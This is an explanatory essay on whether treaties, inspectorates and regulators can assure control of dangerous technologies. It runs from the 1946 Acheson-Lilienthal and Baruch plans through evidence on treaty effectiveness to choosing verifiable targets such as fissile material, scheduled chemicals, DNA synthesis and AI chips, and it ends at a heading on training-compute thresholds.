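# Whether institutions can assure control over powerful technologies

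## What it means to have assurance that a technology is under control

Control of a dangerous technology is the ability to keep its development and use within chosen limits and to correct it when it leaves them. Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about control is true, based on evidence others can examine. A government may control its weapons laboratories and still be unable to convince a rival that it does, and a regulator may feel sure of a reactor that is about to fail. Since 1945 governments have sought both control and assurance through treaties, international inspectorates and national licensing bodies, first for nuclear energy, later for chemical and biological weapons, and now, in proposals and a few early agreements, for artificial intelligence.

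A speed limit outside a school involves monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is the steady collection of information, here by a camera that records every passing car. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule, so somebody has to check that the camera measures correctly and decide whether a given car broke the limit. Enforcement is the response to a violation, such as a fine or a lost licence. The town has control if it can keep traffic slow and slow it down again when drivers speed up. Parents have assurance if they can confirm for themselves, from the records and the camera's calibration, that drivers keep to the limit.

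*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" more narrowly, to cover only what operators do before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure. "Oversight" mostly detects failures and corrects them. Treaties and regulators do both, so the wider sense of "control" suits them better. But the narrow sense is a useful reminder that nobody can control a system without defined limits, some knowledge of how the system behaves, and enough feedback from it.

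People who call a technology "under control" often run three claims together:

- The parties keep the rule.
- Keeping the rule keeps the technology within safe limits.
- If either of these fails, someone notices in time to act.

Assurance that a technology is under control involves three questions: whether parties keep the rules, whether anyone notices in time when they don't, and whether keeping the rules actually makes the technology safe. Evidence on one is not evidence on the others. Every driver outside a school may keep to the speed limit on a morning when ice makes that limit far too high. A speed camera may catch a speeding driver on film that nobody looks at for a month. The sections on treaties cover the first two questions, and the sections on safety and on design assumptions cover the third.

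### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

American officials first posed the whole question in early 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it to propose "effective safeguards by way of inspection and other means". To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, describes how the consultants began by looking for a workable inspection system and then gave up the idea.

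The consultants examined the obvious scheme, in which nations would outlaw the bomb, keep their own atomic industries, and let international inspectors check for cheating. They concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security.

Mining uranium, enriching it and running a reactor that makes plutonium are steps towards both nuclear power and a bomb. A rule that bans only bombs therefore leaves most of the steps towards one legal, and inspectors have to work out what the operator intends to do with the material.

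Every stage from the mine to the weapon, on every possible route, needed some check because no single checkpoint was reliable enough on its own. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. An agency that only inspects does no research of its own, so its knowledge falls behind.

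The consultants gave even more weight to the human side. They cited an estimate that one diffusion plant (a type of uranium enrichment factory) would need 300 inspectors to have any real hope of catching diversion. The inspectors would audit accounts and instruments, question individuals of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Good engineers would not want the job, and the motive for doing it was "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". The inspectors' presence would cause friction in the host country, and each inquiry would amount to a public challenge to a nation's honesty. Accusations of bribery or obstruction, true or false, would follow.

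National rivalry underlay all of this, and Barnard and colleagues called it the heart of the difficulty. A state that suspects its neighbour of having a secret programme has a strong reason to start its own, and inspection does not remove the competition for uranium and industrial capacity that feeds the suspicion.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called inspection a vital component of any system. To make inspection easy, it proposed taking the dangerous activities away from nations altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and hold a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and certain power reactors under licence.

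If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector doesn't have to establish what anyone else's mine is for, because the mine itself is a violation. As Barnard and colleagues put it, it is "not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The Authority's engineers would learn much of what they needed to know by running plants and advising licensees, and systematic inspection could be limited to the control of raw materials. The plants would also be spread across many countries, so a government that seized the ones on its own soil would face rivals with similar plants on theirs. The consultants also required any workable plan to give clear danger signals early enough for other nations to act.

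The design directly addressed rule-keeping and timely warning, but it was weaker on whether following the rules would keep the technology safe. Some of the licensed reactors were to run on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with an isotope that makes it hard to use in a bomb. Newspaper readers thought this was a technical solution. Twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, corrected them in April 1946, in a statement reproduced in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They wrote that building a plant to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plant already existed. A country could therefore hold only denatured fuel, comply fully with its licence, and still be months or a few years from a weapon.

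The consultants had also assumed that rich uranium deposits existed in only a limited number of places, but by the 1950s prospectors had found the ore to be more abundant. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, judges that this made control of the mines unworkable. However, Barnard and colleagues had warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

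### The Baruch Plan and why it failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to lead the negotiations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the American proposal he presented to the UN commission on June 14, kept the Authority but proposed "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, a looser formula than the consultants' monopoly. His main addition was enforcement. The treaty would set penalties in advance for five kinds of offence, from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the Authority's work, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

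Baruch's reason was that other nations would have little time to respond to a violation. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, a nation that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The seizure would warn other nations, but the warning would be useless if the Security Council spent the year arguing about it.

Baruch also specified when the United States would stop making bombs, which the consultants had left open. It would stop, and dispose of its existing stock, only after a control system was working and punishments were in place.

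Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Goldschmidt, a scientist who had advised the French delegation, explains in his 1986 memoir *A forerunner of the NPT?* why neither side could give way. The United States was shrinking its army and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on the secrecy of its industrial sites to protect them from the bomb. The Authority's first task, a world survey of uranium, would have brought foreigners onto Soviet territory long before the Americans gave up any weapons.

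The commission adopted the American principles on December 30, 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an inspectorate that would visit nuclear facilities periodically and investigate suspected violations, but again only after a ban was in force. The majority rejected that proposal in April 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test.

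Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, faults American diplomacy for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But the Soviet record suggests that a more tactful proposal would also have failed. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined", which seems right, though they caution that this is a single case and that historians know the American side much better than the Soviet one.

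The attempt to get states to agree failed in 1946, and no one ever built the Authority. Designers therefore cannot learn from its history whether it would have provided the assurance its inventors hoped for.

### The institutions that came afterwards

States later built a system much closer to the one the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses accounting, inspection and surveillance, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It owns no mines and runs no power reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members renounce them and accept the agency's safeguards.

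In 1948 Goldschmidt and other consultants helped write the case against Gromyko's inspectorate. They dismissed as "completely unrealistic" the idea that nations would renounce the bomb without assurance that everyone else would be stopped from making it. By February 1986, 127 countries without nuclear weapons had renounced it without that assurance, and Goldschmidt saw the irony. The consultants had overestimated how much assurance states would require before signing, but the fact that states signed doesn't show that the assurance they received was adequate.

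The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons themselves but has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks. It also created a standing inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

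The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their nuclear arsenals through two-party treaties. The first agreements, in 1972, froze or capped certain missile systems. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The START treaties of 1991 and 2010 cut long-range forces under similar inspections, and the second expired in February 2026.

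National licensing regulators have legal authority within one country. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. These regulators ask applicants to show that the permitted activity is safe, in some industries through a structured argument called a safety case, whereas an arms inspector checks whether a state is doing what it promised.

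### Frontier AI and the nuclear comparison

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, raises the 1946 question again. These systems could bring large benefits and society-wide harm, and the United States and China are competing over them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", an idea OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, and Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the consultants' concept of international control. Others draw the opposite lesson from the same events. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog essay by Signore Galilei, suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

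The case for the comparison is partly political. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that leaders in the 1940s also faced a fast-moving science, a technological race and a danger that many of them considered existential, and that influential people in the country with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. There is also a physical parallel. Training frontier AI takes a lot of compute (advanced chips and the processing they perform), and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Some works in Hatz's review treat these chips as the uranium of AI. One of them, Baker (2023), argues that if inspectors concentrate on hardware, verification might become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled.

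Hatz adds a defence of comparing AI to nuclear technology that does not depend on the two being alike. Nuclear history offers terms for discussing strategic competition, warnings about what fails, and precedents that make bold proposals easier to take seriously. That is true, but because this defence holds even where the comparison doesn't fit, it cannot show that a particular institution, such as an IAEA for AI, would work.

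The objections bear on all three claims about control. On rule-keeping, software is easy to copy, chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and private companies have already spread AI through the economy, whereas states ran nearly all nuclear work in its first decades. On safe limits, Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to manage because AI, unlike a bomb or a power plant, is a complex adaptive system. Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control frontier AI. On noticing in time, AI may move faster than institutions can respond, and releasing a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) has no direct nuclear counterpart.

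The incentives for nuclear weapons and AI differ too. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point of diminishing returns for AI. AI also hasn't had an event like Hiroshima that made the danger plain to everyone. However, today's great powers know more about each other and have more in common than those of the 1940s did, which should make control easier.

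On balance, people designing controls on AI face the consultants' 1946 objections to inspection but can't rely on their solution. Peaceful and dangerous uses are at least as hard to tell apart in a data centre as in a uranium mine, and an inspectorate that does no research would fall behind even sooner. But the plan for the Authority depended on a raw material with no substitute, and on an industry that hardly existed outside the United States. An international body that tried to take over frontier AI today would have to take it from working companies whose products people already use around the world.

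## Whether treaties have changed what states do

Nobody built the Atomic Development Authority, so the evidence on international rules comes from ordinary treaties, in which states promise to limit themselves. Governments keep most of these promises, but this is weaker evidence that treaties work than it seems, because a state can easily keep a promise to do what it had already planned. Judging whether a treaty worked requires comparing what states did with what they would have done without it.

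### The review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman of York University led the broadest attempt at that comparison, a systematic review published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. The team then pooled the results of 82 higher-quality studies. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, these were the studies that reported enough detail to pool, and they covered 53 treaties. That is a small share of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

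The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour. To put them on one scale, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A result counts as an intended effect if the outcome moved in the direction the treaty was meant to push it. If a treaty had no effect, chance would produce a Z above 2 or below −2 only about one time in twenty.

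Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but the team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief on the review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that some treaties were associated with worse outcomes. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an increase in child labour.

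The team also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to do worse. Effects were largest when measured from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that a future treaty outside trade and finance is unlikely to be worth the effort unless it has an enforcement mechanism.

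### How much the review can support

The advice on enforcement rests on very few treaties. A news report by Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, gives the counts:

| Field | Treaties studied | With an enforcement mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the finding compares two environmental treaties with 31 others, and those two may have differed from the rest in many ways besides enforcement. Security treaties make up only part of the group of 28. No security treaty in the group had an enforcement mechanism, so the review provides no direct evidence on whether adding one to an arms treaty would help.

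The count also covers only mechanisms set out in the treaty itself. States that pursue nuclear weapons have faced sanctions and military threats from other governments, regardless of what the treaty says. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had proposed a wider category that included measures "used by states to encourage compliance", such as naming and shaming.

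The Z-statistic causes a different problem, because it measures how clearly a study detected an effect and is a poor guide to the effect's size. If one treaty raises trade by 2%, and a study of thousands of trading pairs has a standard error of half a percentage point, the Z is 4. If another treaty halves the number of secret weapons programmes, but the standard error is 40 percentage points because only a dozen countries ever considered one, the Z is 1.25, which looks like failure. Trade generates far more data than weapons programmes do, so some of the gap between the fields may come from the amount of data. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade have either not worked or have had too little rigorous study, but their title leaves out the second possibility.

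"Intended effect" is a loose category too. Two of the largest intended effects in the review are a fall in child labour and easier migration under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose main purpose was to lower trade barriers. Researchers who study environmental treaties also disagree about what to measure. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes how some ask whether a treaty solved the problem that prompted it, while others look at outputs or at changes in behaviour. The choice matters because a treaty can change what every member does without solving the problem.

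Averages across a whole field may also hide the conditions under which treaties work. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements*, a later study of military cooperation agreements between pairs of countries, finds that these agreements lead to more cooperation when both partners have ties to the same third countries. The same text could therefore produce much more cooperation between some pairs than others.

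The result on children's rights points to the most serious difficulty, which is that governments choose whether to join. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments join human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the convention may have attracted governments whose records were going to get worse anyway, and comparing members with non-members could make the treaty look responsible for the decline.

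### The selection problem

Countries choose which treaties to join, which can distort any comparison between members and non-members. Suppose a treaty bans a new weapon that 12 of 20 countries have no use for. The other eight would build it if there were no treaty. All 12 join, along with two of the eight. One of those two gives up its plans, and the other builds the weapon in secret. The six countries that stayed out all build it.

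| | Countries | Build the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 | 1 (7%) |
| Non-members | 6 | 6 (100%) |

Seven countries built the weapon with the treaty in place, and eight would have built it without the treaty, so the treaty stopped one country. Its effect looks larger than that because 13 of the 14 members keep the rule, and members are far less likely than non-members to have the weapon.

In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible to join regional treaties banning nuclear weapons. States involved in military conflicts and states with nuclear-related resources were less likely to ratify, so those with the most reason or ability to build a bomb tended to stay out.

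States also choose what a treaty requires. If two rivals each have 100 missiles and plan to build 10 more, both can comply fully with a limit of 120 each without changing their plans. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

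Selection doesn't prove that a treaty is useless, though. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) points out that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, as the invented treaty did. Which effect is larger depends partly on why states join. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) groups the explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, membership benefits, and domestic politics. A state that joins under pressure, or to obtain reactor technology, may still want the weapon, so the treaty has more to restrain than in a state that never wanted it.

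### Enforcement or management

How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on why states break treaties. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that states rarely break them on purpose. They traced most non-compliance to ambiguous wording, to governments that lack the money or skill to comply, and to social and economic changes outside anyone's control. They therefore treated a violation as "a problem to be solved by mutual consultation and analysis" and recommended better dispute resolution, technical and financial help, and transparency.

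They also had practical objections to punishment. Sanctions look illegitimate because only major powers can impose them alone and they work best against weak countries. Punishment can also set off a long series of retaliations that does more harm than the original offence. Transparency could deter even a deliberate cheat, who gains less from a violation that others are likely to discover.

Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance is high and enforcement rare, but argued that this is because states mostly sign agreements that require little of them. States then have little to gain from cheating, and there is little need to punish it. Downs and colleagues called the missing variable "depth of cooperation", the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done otherwise.

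A simple model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries agree to cut tariffs, and each would gain for one period by cheating while the other complies. Let G be that gain, and let B be what a country loses in each later period when the other punishes it by ending cooperation. The countries value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. A punishment lasting T periods deters cheating if

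G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ).

Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, meaning that states value a benefit in the next period at 95% of the same benefit now. Two periods of punishment then outweigh a gain from cheating of up to about 1.85 times the per-period benefit of cooperating, and permanent punishment outweighs a gain of up to 19 times that benefit. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, where tariffs start at 100%, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

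Several arms agreements look shallow, which fits this argument. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for land-based long-range missiles at the numbers the two sides already had or were building, and let both add submarine missiles. The later SALT II agreement cut launchers and bombers but allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, since most of the early cuts in emissions came before ratification.

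When a treaty demanded more, states cheated deliberately. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, as did an Italian cruiser, and two American aircraft carriers displaced about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. Vague wording can't explain ships built well over an explicit limit, although it did explain some other disputes, such as what counted as a naval base. Japan and Italy also had the technical skill to comply.

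Trade also supports the argument. GATT members authorised sanctions only once, partly because the accused country could block them. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead automatically if the offender neither stops nor pays compensation. Enforcement is one plausible reason trade treaties do so well in the Hoffman review, though 11 of the 20 it covered had no enforcement mechanism.

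The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the first START treaty, which cut long-range warheads by about 40%, are difficult cases for Downs and colleagues. Both came at the end of the Cold War and demanded real reductions without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody can say what it would have done without the treaties. That is fair, but it also weakens their own measure, depth, which always depends on a guess about what states would otherwise have done. They also concede that their argument loses its force if few important problems seriously tempt states to cheat.

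Dangerous technologies probably do tempt states to cheat, since a secret weapon can be worth most to a country when no other country has it. The enforcement school therefore has the better case for these technologies. But the management school explains failures that punishment can't fix, such as a ministry with no trained inspectors or a definition that two governments read differently. An arrangement that treats every late report as cheating will end up threatening countries that aren't cheating.

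### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is a good case for testing whether a treaty can limit a dangerous technology, because almost every country has joined and researchers have studied it repeatedly. Bressler (2021), in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. SWP (2026), a German foreign policy institute, counts nine nuclear-armed states and suggests there might have been 20 or 30 without the treaty. The larger figures are guesses, however, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one.

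Statistical studies disagree about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that six of 13 studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study it discusses is Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016).

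Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to compare treaty members with similar non-members. For each country-year (one country in one year), they estimated from observable characteristics how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with similar ones outside it, and used a regression to estimate what difference membership made. In the invented example, they would set aside the twelve countries that had no use for the weapon, compare the two interested members with the six interested non-members, and credit the treaty only for the one that changed course.

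States outside the treaty had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If the estimates are right, membership cut the risk by more than four-fifths.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe. A government that has privately lost interest in the bomb may look just like one that still wants it, and both have reason to deny ever wanting it. If the first joins and the second stays out, the treaty gets credit for a decision the first government made before joining. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they can't measure states' preferences perfectly, but their tests suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result.

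The data are also thin. Few countries have ever built a bomb, and nuclear programmes are secret, so historians disagree about when they began and ended. Changing a few of these dates can change a study's conclusion. CSIS considers the 2016 study the most credible statistical answer so far but thinks the causal question may never be settled. It seems reasonable to believe that the treaty restrained some states, but to put little weight on precise estimates of how much.

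CSIS also describes how a treaty can restrain states that joined with no interest in the weapon. Suppose a government with no nuclear ambitions ratifies the treaty, and a later government wants the bomb. The new leaders inherit the inspectors, and expelling them would alert powerful countries that might respond with sanctions or force. Measures of depth taken at the time of signing, like those of Downs and colleagues, miss this effect because the treaty did not yet constrain the state.

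Treaties can also matter because of the information they reveal. Kaplow (2015) argues that even institutions that only sort states by preference can change outcomes, because several of them together show other governments which states support non-proliferation. In the invented example, everyone learns which six countries to worry about. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that critics who cite North Korea's bomb as proof that the NPT failed overlook the part the treaty and the IAEA played in detection. But other states must still act on a warning, and detection did not keep North Korea from getting the bomb.

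### Technologies that states and scientists gave up

When a state abandons a technology, the order of events can also show whether a rule came before the decision. South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Scheinman (2021) calls it the only nation to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. Its government decided to disarm before joining, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, so the treaty's rules did not force the decision. Membership did give South Africa a recognised way to show others that it had disarmed.

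President Nixon likewise renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. His officials doubted their military value to a country that already had nuclear arms. The Soviet Union signed the same convention and secretly expanded its programme. Because the text was identical for both countries, it can't explain why they behaved differently. The obvious candidate is how much each country wanted the weapons.

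Scientists have paused research without a treaty. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories complied. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, researchers agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The pause shows that a small community can stop briefly when its members share a worry and expect to start again soon. It is weak evidence that they would have given up the technology for good, or that companies and armies competing for it would also have stopped.

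In all three cases, the people who gave something up either no longer wanted it much or gave it up only for a while. Three cases can't establish a general pattern, and successful restraint may leave few traces, since a government that never starts a programme has nothing to dismantle. Still, a rule alone didn't make a state abandon a weapon it was determined to have in any of these cases.

### What a designer can expect

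The states with the least at stake will probably join a new treaty first and comply almost perfectly, so early membership and high compliance are weak evidence that the treaty works. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train AI would have full compliance on its first day but no effect if it were set above anything developers plan to use. A more useful test is to write down, before negotiations finish, what each important party would probably do without an agreement, and later compare its behaviour with that forecast.

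Such a limit may still be worth having if states agree to it before they want to exceed it and if leaving would be conspicuous. The NPT suggests that inspections can make a promise that was easy to make harder for a later government to abandon. This is a reason to set up reporting and inspection early, while the parties give up little by accepting them, and to include the states most likely to want the technology later, even if that takes concessions.

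Deeper limits need stronger enforcement. If a rule requires a state to give up something it values, the designer should plan from the start for deliberate cheating and for a response that hurts the cheating state more than cheating helps it. The treaty itself need not include this response, but someone must be willing to carry it out. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective punishments come from individual states. The treaty should also offer help and clear definitions to governments that are trying to comply, so that inspectors can spend their time on those that are not.

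## Choosing what a rule should limit

A limit is enforceable only if someone can observe a party crossing it. A town that wants fewer injured children outside its school limits driving speed, which a camera can measure. A rule against injuries would help little, because nobody could act on it until a child had been hurt. Most rules on dangerous technologies likewise limit something observable that stands in for the danger.

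Assurance can be no better than the link between what a rule limits and the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose inspectors could prove that nobody had crossed a limit, but there was a one-in-three chance that somebody had built the dangerous technology without crossing it. Confidence that nobody had built it could not exceed two in three, and hiring more inspectors would not raise it.

Speed is a good stand-in because a faster car hits harder, and that will still be true in ten years. A good target for a rule on technology passes five tests:

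- The dangerous use needs it.
- It is scarce, so inspectors have few suppliers and sites to watch.
- It is visible enough for inspectors to find and measure.
- It is hard to replace with something the rule doesn't cover.
- It is separable, so a limit on it leaves harmless uses mostly alone.

If violators don't need the thing a rule limits, or can replace it, they get around the rule. If it is common or hard to see, they hide it. If it can't be separated from ordinary activity, the rule burdens so much of that activity that governments may refuse to sign it.

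### How dual use affects agreement

Researchers have studied separability the most, because almost every weapons technology is dual-use, meaning it has both military and civilian applications. In a 2023 article in *International Organization*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that calling a technology dual-use explains little by itself, and that the prospects for an arms agreement depend on two features of the technology.

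The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a country develops and deploys it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector checking one thing sees many others, so close inspection reveals more secrets.

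If a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, states need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
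| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of bomb material: agreement with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

Long-range rockets are the best evidence for the theory. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but each country used the same boosters and similar launch pads for its missiles and its spacecraft. The Americans demanded inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, and space rockets had grown larger and looked different from missiles. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. In contrast, peaceful spacecraft became harder to distinguish from anti-satellite weapons, because a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. As a result, three rounds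 of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

Other things also changed over those years, including the balance of forces and relations between the two governments, and Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters, all else being equal. They also did the classifying themselves. But the rocket case is persuasive because the negotiators' own demands changed when the hardware did.

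Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. They suggest that states limit what others do with such technologies instead of what they possess, though states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so their results are weaker evidence about a rule on chips than about a rule on AI weapons. They add that most of the excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement has limited them.

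### Bomb material, chemicals, DNA and chips

Fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, comes closest to passing all five tests. Every nuclear weapon needs it, and nothing can replace it. Making it requires an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. It does worst on separability because nuclear power needs the same plants, as the consultants found in 1946. The NPT's negotiators left production legal and relied on inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states could accept this because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and inspecting them reveals little about a country's other forces.

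The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Sarin, on the first list, has almost no peaceful use, so tight limits on it have little effect on industry. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use large quantities of it to make plastics, so it is on the third list, with much lighter controls.

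Attackers can get around the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, its lists of controlled chemicals, by using a chemical that isn't on them. The Novichok nerve agents were unlisted when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and members added them only the following year. Chlorine, which attackers used in Syria, is still unlisted. Both uses were illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. But routine inspections rely heavily on the schedules, so unlisted chemicals get less attention.

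Pathogens are hard to keep scarce because they grow. One vial can become a stockpile, anthrax bacteria live in soil, and vaccine makers use much of the equipment that a weapons programme would. DNA synthesis, the making of DNA to order, is a better target for a rule. Fewer companies make long stretches of DNA than use them, and the makers can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens. A rule that covered only virus samples would miss viruses built from synthetic DNA. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail.

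However, DNA synthesis is also becoming less scarce, since laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that make DNA. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson was already worried about gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200.

Frontier AI depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking these chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting chips and installing cameras.

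AI chips do worst on separability, because the chips that train a dangerous model can also translate documents or design drugs, and a cap on chips would limit all of these uses. Developers can also make up for missing chips with older ones or better algorithms, though this takes time. Limiting chips is therefore a crude measure, but tracking them is still useful. Most proposals and laws instead target the computation used to train a single model.

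### Thresholds for training compute

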